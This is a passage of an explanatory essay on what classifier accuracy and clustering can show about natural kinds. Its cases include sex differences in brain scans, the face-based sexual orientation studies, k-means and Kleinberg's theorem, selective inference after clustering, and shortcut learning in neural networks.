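Now add up all 100 measurements for each person. The group averages of this total differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20, while its standard deviation within each group is only √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The groups are therefore 2 standard deviations apart. In general, for independent measurements with differences d₁, d₂ and so on, the distance is

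D = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

and the best possible accuracy is

Φ(D/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. The cutoff sits halfway between the groups, D/2 from each average, so Φ(D/2) of each group falls on the correct side. With D = 2, that is Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

If the two groups were pooled without labels, a plot of their totals would have one hump. Two equal groups with the same spread form a single hump when D ≤ 2. This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards beyond that. If D is less than 2, the point halfway between the averages lies in the downward-bending part of both curves, so their sum peaks there. If D is more than 2, both curves bend upwards at that point, which leaves a dip. At exactly 2, the hump has a flat top. The groups lie furthest apart on the total, so no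 other weighted sum of the measurements would have two humps.

| D | Best accuracy | Shape of the pooled data along the best axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | one hump |
| 1 | 69% | one hump |
| 2 | 84% | one hump with a flat top |
| 2.56 | 90% | two humps, with a dip 16% below the peaks |
| 4 | 98% | two humps, with a dip 73% below the peaks |

If the 19 brain regions varied independently, differences of 0.22 in all of them would allow 68 per cent accuracy, and differences of 0.38 would allow 80 per cent. Del Giudice's group and Rosenblatt reported accuracies in a similar range. Real regions are correlated, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that such accuracies do not require a large difference in any region. *Sex differences in the human brain*, a review that treats these differences as biologically real, also warns against taking accurate classification as evidence that they are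 large.

Correlations can further widen the gap in accuracy between single measurements and combinations, which was Rosenblatt's main point. Suppose that two regions have a correlation of 0.99 within each sex, and that one is 0.3 standard deviations larger in men and the other 0.3 larger in women. Either region alone gives 56 per cent accuracy. Subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the variation they share. The groups then lie more than 4 standard deviations apart, and accuracy can reach 98 per cent.

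D also depends on what researchers choose to measure. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* found D = 2.71 between men and women on a personality questionnaire, and D = 1.71 after dropping the trait that differed most. By the formula, dropping that trait lowers the best possible accuracy from 91 to 80 per cent and changes the distribution of the pooled data from two humps to one.

A sample whose scores form a single hump can still contain more than one kind of thing. The assayer's pyrite and gold are different minerals, but their yellowness scores were also 2 standard deviations apart, so they would form the same single hump. We can't tell how many kinds a sample contains from the accuracy or the number of humps unless we also know something about what the members of each group share.

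### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

Lockhart quotes Rosenblatt's explanation of his method: "a classifier can only achieve perfect classification if the data points are well separated". Rosenblatt adds that a particular classifier may still do no better than guessing on well-separated data, as gradient descent did with the lamp and its 25 wired switches.

A claim that a classifier separates groups has to refer to held-out people, because with 1,000 measurements per scan, a hyperplane can perfectly separate any labelling of 40 scans. Groups that a boundary separates also need not have a gap between them. A tape measure can perfectly sort people into those above and below 170 centimetres, but heights vary continuously, with no break at 170.

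Nobody in the dispute achieved perfect classification. A held-out score of 80 per cent shows that the measurements are distributed differently in the two groups. The 20 per cent of cases that were misclassified may reflect real overlap between the groups, or only a shortcoming of the data or the program. Critics who read the 20 per cent as the share of people with the "wrong" brain make the same kind of mistake as those who read the 80 per cent as the share with the right one.

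Lockhart notes that running more classifiers can only help those who defend a category. Statistical significance adds to this imbalance. In a test set of 10,000 people split into two equal groups, 51 per cent accuracy is significantly better than chance at the usual 5 per cent level, although the groups would overlap almost completely.

Lockhart collected 53 papers, published or posted up to early 2021, that predicted sex from brain scans. The best accuracy in each paper ranged from 51 to 98 per cent and averaged 82. Accuracy improved little over time or with larger samples. For two bell curves of equal size and spread, 82 per cent accuracy corresponds to D = 1.83, and the combined distribution still has a single peak. Many of the scores were probably too high, because researchers had not controlled for head size or had tested on small samples that were not independent.

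Twenty-six of the papers tested for sex differences, aiming to show that brains come in two forms. Another 16 used sex to demonstrate a new method and treated high accuracy as evidence that the method was good. One of these papers called gender "the golden standard in the neuroimaging field". Lockhart sees this as circular, because some scientists use accurate programs to argue that there are two types of brain, while others use the two types to argue that their programs are accurate.

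To compare two methods of classifying brains by sex, researchers need only reliable labels, and participants' recorded sex is fairly reliable whether or not brains form two types. The problem arises when someone cites the better method's accuracy as evidence that the two types exist. A field that rewards researchers for separating men and women best will also tend to publish its highest scores, so readers who treat those scores as neutral measurements will overestimate the separation.

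### Later results

Joel, Persico and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, avoided the imbalance by training a program on brains from one sex only, so that it learned what was normal for that sex. The program then classified new brains from both sexes as normal or abnormal. A brain was abnormal if its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set was too large. If typical male and female brains differed, a program trained on male brains should have classified more male brains than female ones as normal.

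The program passed women's and men's brains as normal at similar rates, whichever sex it had trained on. In a sample of 466 women and 466 men, with measurements of 116 brain regions, women were 1.09 times as likely as men to pass when the program had trained on women, and 1.07 times as likely when it had trained on men. Grouping the brains by similarity, without labels, also produced large groups with similar proportions of each sex. Only some small groups were lopsided, and *Q&A with Daphna Joel* reports that one sex outnumbered the other six to one in some of these.

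These findings are consistent with the classifiers' accuracy. In the example with 100 measurements, the expected squared distance is 200 between two people of the same group and 204 between people of different groups. A program that judges by overall distance would barely detect the groups, but a trained classifier gets 84 per cent because it uses only the axis along which they differ. For the same reason, Joel and colleagues' method could miss a sharp difference along an axis with little variation, such as the difference between the two correlated regions. They tried several ways of transforming the data, which reduces but does not remove this risk, and they acknowledge that their measure of similarity is mathematical, not biological.

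They also trained classifiers in four geographical regions and applied each one elsewhere. The brain type typical of one sex in one sample could be typical of the other sex in another. If so, part of what a classifier learns is specific to the local population. The volume-matched program's 85 per cent accuracy on a second cohort is evidence against frequent reversals, since a classifier relying on a pattern that usually reversed would have scored below 50 per cent.

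A much larger dataset also supports Joel's argument. *Testing the masculinization hypothesis in a sample of 23,935 human brains* tested, for each of 289 measures, whether men and women seem to have the same two underlying forms in different proportions. This explanation fit best for all but three measures. Within individual brains, some measures were probably in the form more common in women and others in the form more common in men.

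Ryali and colleagues (2024), a Stanford University team, make the strongest recent claim for two types. They trained a deep network on recordings of brain activity over time. PsyPost's *AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals* reports an accuracy of 90.21 to 91.17 per cent. Beautiful Minds' *Researchers are able to classify* reports that the result held up in three independent cohorts of young adults, and that the team thought it refuted the idea that brains lie on a continuum between male and female.

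Replication in new cohorts makes leakage and chance unlikely explanations for the accuracy, but it does not rule out a continuum. If the activity patterns followed two equal bell curves along the network's best axis, then at 90 per cent accuracy the density of people midway between the peaks would be only 16 per cent lower than at the peaks, so many people would still fall in the middle.

A classifier's output can also make groups look further apart than they are. In the example with 100 measurements, the best possible classifier gives 48 per cent of people a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and about 10 per cent a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A chart of these probabilities would have two peaks, near 0 and 1, although the measurements have a single hump. Converting the measurements into probabilities creates the two peaks.

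A classifier's probabilities also don't by themselves show that the things it classifies lie on a continuum. The assayer's program gives every grain a probability between 0 and 1, but minerals don't lie on a continuum from pyrite to gold. Lockhart describes a paper by Zhang and colleagues (2021) that used a classifier's probabilities to place brains on a scale from female to male and concluded from this that the human brain is best described as a continuum.

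### Predicting the label and learning from it

In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) argues that the two camps mostly agree about the results but disagree about what would count as two brain types. She thinks both make implausible assumptions about natural kinds. Using cluster theories such as Boyd's, she concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds, and that supervised classification should not be confused with scientific classification.

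Boyd's account fits badly with both camps' standards. It lets the members of a kind vary and makes no single property indispensable, so Joel's demand for consistency is too strict. Most tigers would fail a test that required every typical tiger feature. High accuracy is too lenient a standard, because a classifier can achieve it using any recorded difference, even if few other properties vary with it.

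Supervised learning also differs from scientific classification in that the learner is given its categories and searches for whatever distinguishes them. If a researcher labelled people's brains by month of birth, or by whether the people rented their homes, the learner would search in the same way and might succeed. Its output could not show that the categories were not worth having. A scientist has to choose which categories to use, and judges them by what else they reveal.

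One could argue that reliable prediction is itself evidence of shared structure. Khalidi's *Are Sexes Natural Kinds?* gives this view some support. He argues that good classifications work because they rest on properties that reliably indicate many others, and that if science does not reveal nature's kinds, it is unclear what would. If a program can predict sex from 100 measurements, then sex is connected with those measurements taken together, which looks rather like a cluster of properties.

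But features can predict a category well even when the category predicts the features very poorly. Joel made this point in 2015, when she accepted that one can predict sex from a brain but denied that one can predict a brain's particular mosaic from sex. In the arithmetic example, the 100 measurements together predict the group with 84 per cent accuracy, yet the group accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in any one measurement. Someone who knows that a lump is gold knows its density, but someone who knows that a person belongs to the group with the higher average can guess whether a given measurement is above the midpoint with only 54 per cent accuracy.

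Group membership accounts for half of the variance in the total of the 100 measurements. This is weak evidence for the category, since the reason for using the total is that it separates the groups. A fairer test would hold out some measurements as well as some people. Researchers could choose the axis using the remaining measurements, then test how well the category predicts the held-out ones.

Ryali and colleagues built two further models on the brain features that distinguished the sexes, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization*. One predicted cognitive performance only in men, and the other only in women. If this holds up, a researcher can infer from a person's sex which model to use, an inference the sex label was not designed to support. This is better evidence for two kinds of brain than the 90 per cent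 accuracy. Still, each model predicts how people of one sex differ from each other, so it does not show that they share a type of brain.

The reply also treats two candidates for a natural kind as one. Biologists call an animal female if it produces the larger type of sex cell and male if it produces the smaller, and Khalidi asks whether this difference brings enough others with it for the sexes to be natural kinds. A positive answer would apply to whole organisms. Men have larger hands than women on average, for reasons connected with sex, and a program could make a good guess at someone's sex from their glove size, but it would not follow that there are two natural kinds of hand. Ward's distinction therefore still holds. Accuracy has some value as a clue, because researchers can infer from it that something connects the label with the inputs, and where to start looking for it.

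Del Giudice, whose group had used classifiers to argue against Joel, has since criticized careless inference from machine learning. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (2024), he describes the fallacy as ubiquitous in scientific applications and a source of seriously distorted conclusions.

### Sexual orientation and photographs of faces

Photographs raise a further problem, because a program may predict a trait from how people present themselves. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski claimed that neural networks can detect sexual orientation from faces, based on pictures from a dating website. Given one picture each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, their program picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 per cent. With five pictures of each person, the figures rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski linked the result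 to a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell offered a more ordinary explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed in how often they wore glasses or make-up and in their facial hair. They also argued that camera angle can make a jaw look wider or a forehead larger, so an apparent difference in bone structure might come from how people photograph themselves.

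A 2019 replication by John Leuner, using 20,910 photographs from dating websites, predicted sexual orientation with 68 per cent accuracy for men and 77 per cent for women. Some of its findings count against the critics, because the programs' answers did not depend on deliberate changes to a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or pose, and pose was unrelated to sexual orientation in these pictures. But a program that saw only heavily blurred faces still reached 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women. Such blurring leaves little of a face except its brightness and main colours, so much of the pattern may come from the photograph rather than from facial structure.

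## Finding categories without labels

People give a supervised learner its categories, which is one reason Ward does not treat its success as scientific classification. *Unsupervised learning* uses no labels. In *clustering*, a common form of it, an algorithm receives only measurements and sorts the examples into groups of similar ones, called clusters. Suppose the assayer threw away her chemical results, ran such an algorithm on her grains, and got back one group of gold and one of pyrite. The algorithm would also have returned two groups if every grain had been pyrite, so its output alone would not show that it had discovered two minerals.

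### How k-means divides anything

K-means, one of the most popular clustering algorithms, requires the user to choose the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, often examples picked at random, and repeats two steps. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its examples. It stops when no example changes group. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the examples and their centres, so the algorithm always stops.

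Take seven grains with yellowness scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. With k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2, k-means proceeds as follows:

| Round | Centres | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 / 2 to 7 |
| 2 | 1 and 4.5 | 1 and 2 / 3 to 7 |
| 3 | 1.5 and 5 | 1 to 3 / 4 to 7 |
| 4 | 2 and 5.5 | no change |

The scores are evenly spaced, so there is no natural break between 3 and 4. If the centres start at 6 and 7 instead, the boundary ends up between 4 and 5. Even so, the grouping looks successful by the usual measure. The total squared distance is 28 with one centre and 7 with two, so the groups account for 75 per cent of the variance.

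In a large sample from a single bell curve, k-means with k = 2 splits the data at the average, and the split accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. The algorithm can't detect that the data form a single group, because the user chooses the number of groups in advance.

### What the user supplies instead of labels

Suppose the assayer has two grains of each mineral, one 1 millimetre across and the other 3 millimetres. The gold has a density of 19 grams per cubic centimetre and the pyrite 5. Two grains of the same mineral are 2 units apart, and two grains of the same size are 14 apart, so the best division into two groups is by mineral. If she records the diameters in micrometres, two grains of the same mineral are 2,000 units apart, and the best division is by size.

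A common remedy is to divide each measurement by its standard deviation, which places the four grains at the corners of a square. Grouping them by mineral then fits exactly as well as grouping them by size, and the starting centres determine which grouping the algorithm returns. Neither grouping is wrong, since someone designing a sieve would want the grains grouped by size. But if the assayer picks a scale on which density dominates, she is specifying which difference matters, as she used to do with her labels.

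One might hope for an algorithm good enough to make such choices unnecessary. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that there are limits to what any algorithm can do. He considered functions that take the distances between all pairs of examples and return a division into groups, and he set three conditions:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups. (Switching to micrometres is a different change, because it stretches only one of the two measurements.)
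- *Richness*: for every possible division of the examples, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups does not change the groups.

No function meets all three. If one did, richness would require it to put every example in its own group for some set of distances, A, and all of them in one group for another set, B. Multiplying B by a large enough number makes every distance at least as long as the corresponding one in A, and by scale invariance the function still returns a single group. But every distance in A is between groups, so the enlarged B is A with those distances stretched. By consistency, the function should therefore put every example in its own group, which contradicts its returning a single group.

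Any two of the conditions can hold together. For example, an algorithm that keeps merging the two groups with the closest members violates only richness if it stops when k groups remain, and only scale invariance if it stops when the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart.

Consistency is the easiest condition to doubt. Suppose a loose group of ten grains contracts into two tight groups of five. No distance within the original group has grown, but it would be reasonable to now see two groups instead of one. So the theorem rules out one ideal of a neutral algorithm, but it doesn't show that all clustering is arbitrary.

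### Testing a cluster

K-means returns groups from any data, so evidence that the groups are real has to come from elsewhere. The assayer can test their stability by drawing many random subsamples, clustering each one, and counting how often each pair of grains lands in the same group. Unstable groups are suspect, but stable ones may not be real either. If the data follow a single bell curve, k-means splits every large sample in two near the average, so nearly every pair of grains gets the same result each time.

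She can also compare her result with a *null model*, which generates simulated data with no groups. She clusters many simulated samples and checks how often the division accounts for at least as much of the variance as it did in her own data. This is similar to a permutation test, but the result depends on which null model she chooses. On the original tray, where pyrite scores clustered around 0 and gold scores around 2, k-means would account for about 68 per cent of the variance. If her null model is a single bell curve, the figure for simulated data is 64 per cent, and with enough grains she could detect the difference. If her null model spreads the scores evenly over a range, the figure is 75 per cent, and the two minerals would look less grouped than the simulated data.

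A more demanding test is whether the groups differ in properties that weren't used to form them, since membership in a natural kind should, by definition, support inferences about such properties. If the assayer clusters grains by density, she can check whether the groups also differ in melting point. Cancer researchers who group tumours can check whether patients' survival times differ between groups.

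Even this test can mislead if the algorithm has cut a smooth range in two. If we divide adults at the median height, the two halves will also differ in weight and shoe size, though we used neither to divide them. Similarly, if tumours vary smoothly in how aggressive they are, almost any cut will produce groups with different survival. We should therefore check whether group membership improves our predictions once we know the underlying measurement. If we already know someone's height, knowing which half they belong to won't help us predict their weight. But knowing that a grain is gold tells us far more about its melting point than a slightly more precise measurement of its density.

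### False differences between clusters

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in individual cells. Biologists often cluster the cells to look for new cell types, then use the same data to test which genes differ between the clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) notes that this is commonly called *double dipping* and warns that the significant differences may just be an artefact of the clustering.

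For example, suppose 100 grains of one mineral have yellowness scores from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. K-means divides them into two groups of about 50, whose averages differ by about 1.6. If the assayer had formed the groups before looking at the scores, the standard error of the difference would be √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a difference of 1.6 would be eight standard errors, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. But the averages differ only because the algorithm put the yellower grains in one group and the paler ones in the other.

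Held-out data do not solve the problem. Suppose she clusters 50 of the grains and assigns each of the other 50 to the nearer centre. She has to use their yellowness to assign them, so the yellower grains again end up together, and the p-value among the held-out grains is still about 10⁻⁸. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same failure in simulations. The held-out labels in clustering come from the measurements being tested, whereas in supervised learning someone assigns them independently of the program.

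Gao and colleagues correct the test with *selective inference*, which allows for the fact that the data determined which groups to compare. They ask how often a difference this large would arise among datasets that produce these same clusters, if the clusters really had equal means. To make this calculable, they keep the rest of the data fixed and imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages. Let S be the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters. If d is the observed distance and D is the distance that would arise by chance, then

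p = P(D ≥ d | D is in S)

No gap separates the two groups of 50 grains, so moving them even slightly closer together would make some grains near the boundary switch groups. If S begins at 1.58, then p = P(D ≥ 1.60)/P(D ≥ 1.58), which is about 0.45 even though both probabilities are tiny. With a wide gap, S begins well below the observed distance, so p can be small. In one simulated example from Gao and colleagues, the clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more.

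They worked out the calculation for hierarchical clustering, which starts with each example as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) provides a version for k-means. Biologists usually want to know about particular genes, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) provides a test for one measurement at a time.

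Gao and colleagues tried their test on blood cells whose types other researchers had identified before sequencing. They asked for three clusters each time.

| Cells | Clusters | Ordinary p-values | Corrected p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 memory T cells | 64, 428 and 108 cells | all below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 |
| 200 memory T cells, 200 B cells and 200 monocytes | almost exactly the three types | all below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ or lower |

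The earlier identification independently confirms the clusters in the mixed sample but does not support the divisions among the memory T cells. The ordinary test could not distinguish these two cases. In the successful case, clustering rediscovered cell types that biologists already knew. The failure is not quite certain, because Gao and colleagues say only that they know of no true clusters among the memory T cells.

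The corrected test can miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length and compared five pairs of clusters from different species. The test detected a difference in only two pairs, although the other three pairs also looked far apart on a plot. So a large corrected p-value does not show that two clusters belong to the same category.

The test also assumes that the measurements follow bell curves, but sequencing produces counts. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) simulated 1,000 datasets of random counts without any groups, and found that selective inference still gave too many false positives. Its alternative, *count splitting*, randomly divides each cell's counts for each gene between two tables. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the two tables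 are independent. Biologists can then cluster the cells using one table and test for differences using the other. This works where holding out cells failed, because the counts being tested played no part in assigning the cells to groups.

### Do clustering algorithms identify natural kinds?

In 2023 the philosopher David Watson claimed that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms, or something very much like them. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) describes the exchange that followed. Watson thinks it makes no difference whether a brain or a computer does the grouping. His best argument is that an algorithm replaces murky disputes about identity with precise notions of similarity. Two people who disagree about whether the four grains divide by mineral or by size could trace their disagreement to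 the scale each had used. Watson also thinks a coarse grouping and a fine one can both be right, as answers to different questions. He does not define a natural kind as whatever an ideal algorithm would return, because some kinds may be impossible to compute.

Tom Sterkenburg, who with Grünwald had defended learning theory against the no-free-lunch theorems, replied that success depends mainly on the user, who must choose a measure of distance before the algorithm can start. The algorithm will find natural kinds only if that measure suits them. He also argued that clustering has no clear criteria of success, and cited Kleinberg's theorem in support. Supervised learning has held-out accuracy and the guarantees of learning theory, but there is no comparable guarantee that k-means will find natural kinds, even with the right distance measure.

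In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) claimed only that some clustering algorithms identify some natural kinds. He argued that if choosing a distance measure is not part of a clustering algorithm, then choosing what a supervised learner should minimise is not part of its algorithm either, and little is left of the idea of an algorithm. He also pointed out that we can judge clusters by whether they are stable and generalise to new data. According to Mollema, Watson's restated claim is that clustering, or something very much like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds.

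Mollema argues, against Sterkenburg, that whether a group is a natural kind is an empirical question, so an algorithm can help scientists answer it even if nobody has proved that the algorithm is ideal. He also argues, against Watson, that human grouping often fails to track natural kinds. For example, people use the word "water" for many liquids that contain much besides H₂O. Mollema would therefore drop "natural" from Watson's claim and say only that we identify kinds by clustering.

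The short HLRS blog post *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* proposes that algorithms construct clusters, which someone else has to identify with natural kinds. It notes that Watson himself wants other methods to corroborate the clusters, such as comparing the survival of patients with different subtypes of a disease.

Sterkenburg is right that the user's choices matter a lot, since changing the units turned a division by mineral into a division by size. But the algorithm contributes something too. Gao and colleagues used 500 genes per cell, and nobody could have sorted 600 such cells by eye, even with the distance measure already chosen. Kleinberg's theorem also gives Sterkenburg less support if we don't require consistency. Watson's restated claim is harder to reject, partly because "something very much like" clustering could cover almost any comparison of similar things. Mollema's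 example counts against likening clustering to everyday language, but chemists can group liquids by their boiling points whatever people call them.

### When a network learns the distance

Researchers often use a network to measure the distance between images. They train it without category labels and treat two images as similar if they produce similar activity inside the network. The training method determines which images count as similar, and the similarity may be based on irrelevant features.

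Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied this with PubMedCLIP, a network that had learned to match medical images with text. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays of people without COVID-19 with 535 images from an online collection that included COVID-19 cases, and trained a classifier on the network's internal activity. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, with both classes weighted equally. It classified all the older X-rays correctly, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the online images without it.

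A technique called BiLRP helps explain why a network represents two images as similar. It breaks down the similarity into contributions from pairs of features, one from each image. In one example, two COVID-19 X-rays counted as similar because both had text on them. The text was a real similarity, but it would not help to diagnose a disease.

The irrelevant feature varied with the training method. CLIP, a general network that also learned from images and text, matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone, relied on the trucks themselves. But in photographs of people with fish, all three networks relied on the people rather than the fish. When the researchers kept only photographs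 with people in them and rebalanced the types of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent for Barlow Twins.

They blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to treat different crops of one photograph as similar, and a person in the middle of the photograph is often enough to match the crops. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and text and faces in the images help it do so. A network trained with labels generally did better in these tests. Captions are arguably a loose kind of label, so CLIP doesn't learn entirely without labels, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins do.

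Similar problems occur in *anomaly detection*, which looks for examples unlike those in the training set. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it studied relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, and that combining several detectors reduced the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues later tested a detector that looks for manufacturing defects by measuring how far a product's image is from the nearest images of sound products. The detector relied partly on fine-grained variation in the background. When they resized the images with a better method, which smoothed this variation away, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

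## How training chooses among predictive features

Labels generally helped networks avoid irrelevant features in the tests by Kauffmann and colleagues, but they don't rule out shortcuts. When the assayer photographed gold in the morning and pyrite in the afternoon, a network could have predicted every label from either the look of the grains or the light. The labels don't indicate which of the two she meant it to use, so what it learns depends on how training proceeds.

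### When two features fit equally well

Suppose her program receives two numbers per photograph. The first, x₁, measures the light and is 3 for every gold grain and −3 for every pyrite grain. The second, x₂, measures how rounded the grain is (gold often forms nuggets, and pyrite forms cubes) and is 1 for gold and −1 for pyrite. The program computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is 3w₁ + w₂ for every gold grain and −(3w₁ + w₂) for every pyrite grain, so the loss depends only on 3w₁ + w₂. The weights (2, 0), which use only the light, therefore have the same loss as the weights (0, 6), which use only the shape.

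Gradient descent nevertheless gives more weight to the light. The slope for each weight is (p − y) times its input, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. If both weights start at zero, they are 1.8 and 0.6 by the time z reaches 6 for a gold grain, and the light contributes 5.4 of the 6. If the assayer then photographs a gold grain in the afternoon, z = 1.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.8, and the program assigns a probability of 99 per cent to pyrite.

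Further training hardly helps. When z is 6, p is 0.9975, so the slopes are about 200 times smaller than they were at the start. Once the light predicts the labels well, there is almost no push left to learn about shape. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) cites a theory of this effect, called gradient starvation, as a reason why ordinary training may favour shortcuts, especially simple ones. ("OOD" means out of distribution, that is, on data from a different source.)

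The assayer could fix this example by putting both inputs on the same scale. In a deep network the difference is harder to remove, because some features take more computation to extract than others.

### Simple features and complex ones

A program that has to tell white swans from bears could use colour, which works except on polar bears, or shape, which works nearly always but needs a more complicated rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to introduce their measure of a feature's simplicity, which is the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece because each class lies on one side of a single cut, while a slab feature needs several because the classes alternate as its value increases.

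In a feature with three slabs, the positive examples might lie at −1 and +1 and the negative ones at 0. Both classes then average 0, so training doesn't consistently raise or lower a weight that multiplies this number, much as with the weight on a single switch of the lamp. The network first has to form units that respond to the two ends separately. Networks still do this quickly with five or seven slabs.

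Shah and colleagues gave each example 50 numbers, one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. When they shuffled the linear feature, the network's score fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 slab features at once, the network's score remained perfect and its confidence did not change. The result was the same with 249 slab features and one linear feature.

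The networks could have learned the slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained on the same number of examples, accuracy was 100 per cent. They also proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a simplified dataset, it gives the linear feature a much larger weight than the slab feature, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

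Another version of the experiment used pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph underneath, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, and swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

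A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the label better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature until it could predict only 95 per cent of labels, and combined it with seven-slab features that predicted all of them. Held-out accuracy was only 94 to 95 per cent, and it fell to 50 per cent when they shuffled the linear feature. Training accuracy was above 98 per cent, so the networks seem to have memorised the training examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning a slab feature. A preference for simple features can therefore make a network miss a real pattern, even when the test examples come from the same population as the training examples.

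Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because they had all learned the same feature. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading versions of the examples, did not solve it either.

All this evidence comes from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is general. Real photographs don't come with their features ranked by simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had relied on artificial data because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues supply one for networks with a single hidden layer and report that the bias holds there.

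### What a network can already do before training

Counting straight pieces is one way to measure how easy a feature is. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead measured how well a probe could read the feature from an untrained network. Even with random weights, a network's units respond to differences in the input. For example, a unit that mixes an image's red, green and blue values at random will usually respond differently to a red square and a blue one.

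Hermann and Lampinen used images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In untrained networks, probes read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. When the two were colour and shape, probes could read colour almost perfectly after training, but shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, probes read shape more accurately. In some layers, training partly erased the feature that probes read less accurately, so that it was harder to read than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

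In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 bits. The first 16 held an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other 16 held a difficult one that required an exclusive or, as in the lamp with two wired switches. The difficult feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The network was able to learn it, and relied on it when the easy feature was nearly useless. But when the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the network relied mainly on that. This is the wrong choice if the two features err independently, because the odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of the difficult one whenever they disagree. A perfect learner would always follow the difficult feature and score 90 per cent.

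The network trained on only 256 examples, and a larger sample might have changed the balance. Still, both papers conclude that training can favour a worse predictor because it is easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features it will come to use.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

The best-known medical example of a shortcut comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 of them from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of images had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

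They trained networks on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and tested them on other patients. They used the Indiana data only for testing. Each score below is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
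|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but within either hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. Its advantage appears only when the test compares patients from different hospitals. In roughly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the patient without it was from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that a program that ranked patients only by hospital would score 0.861.

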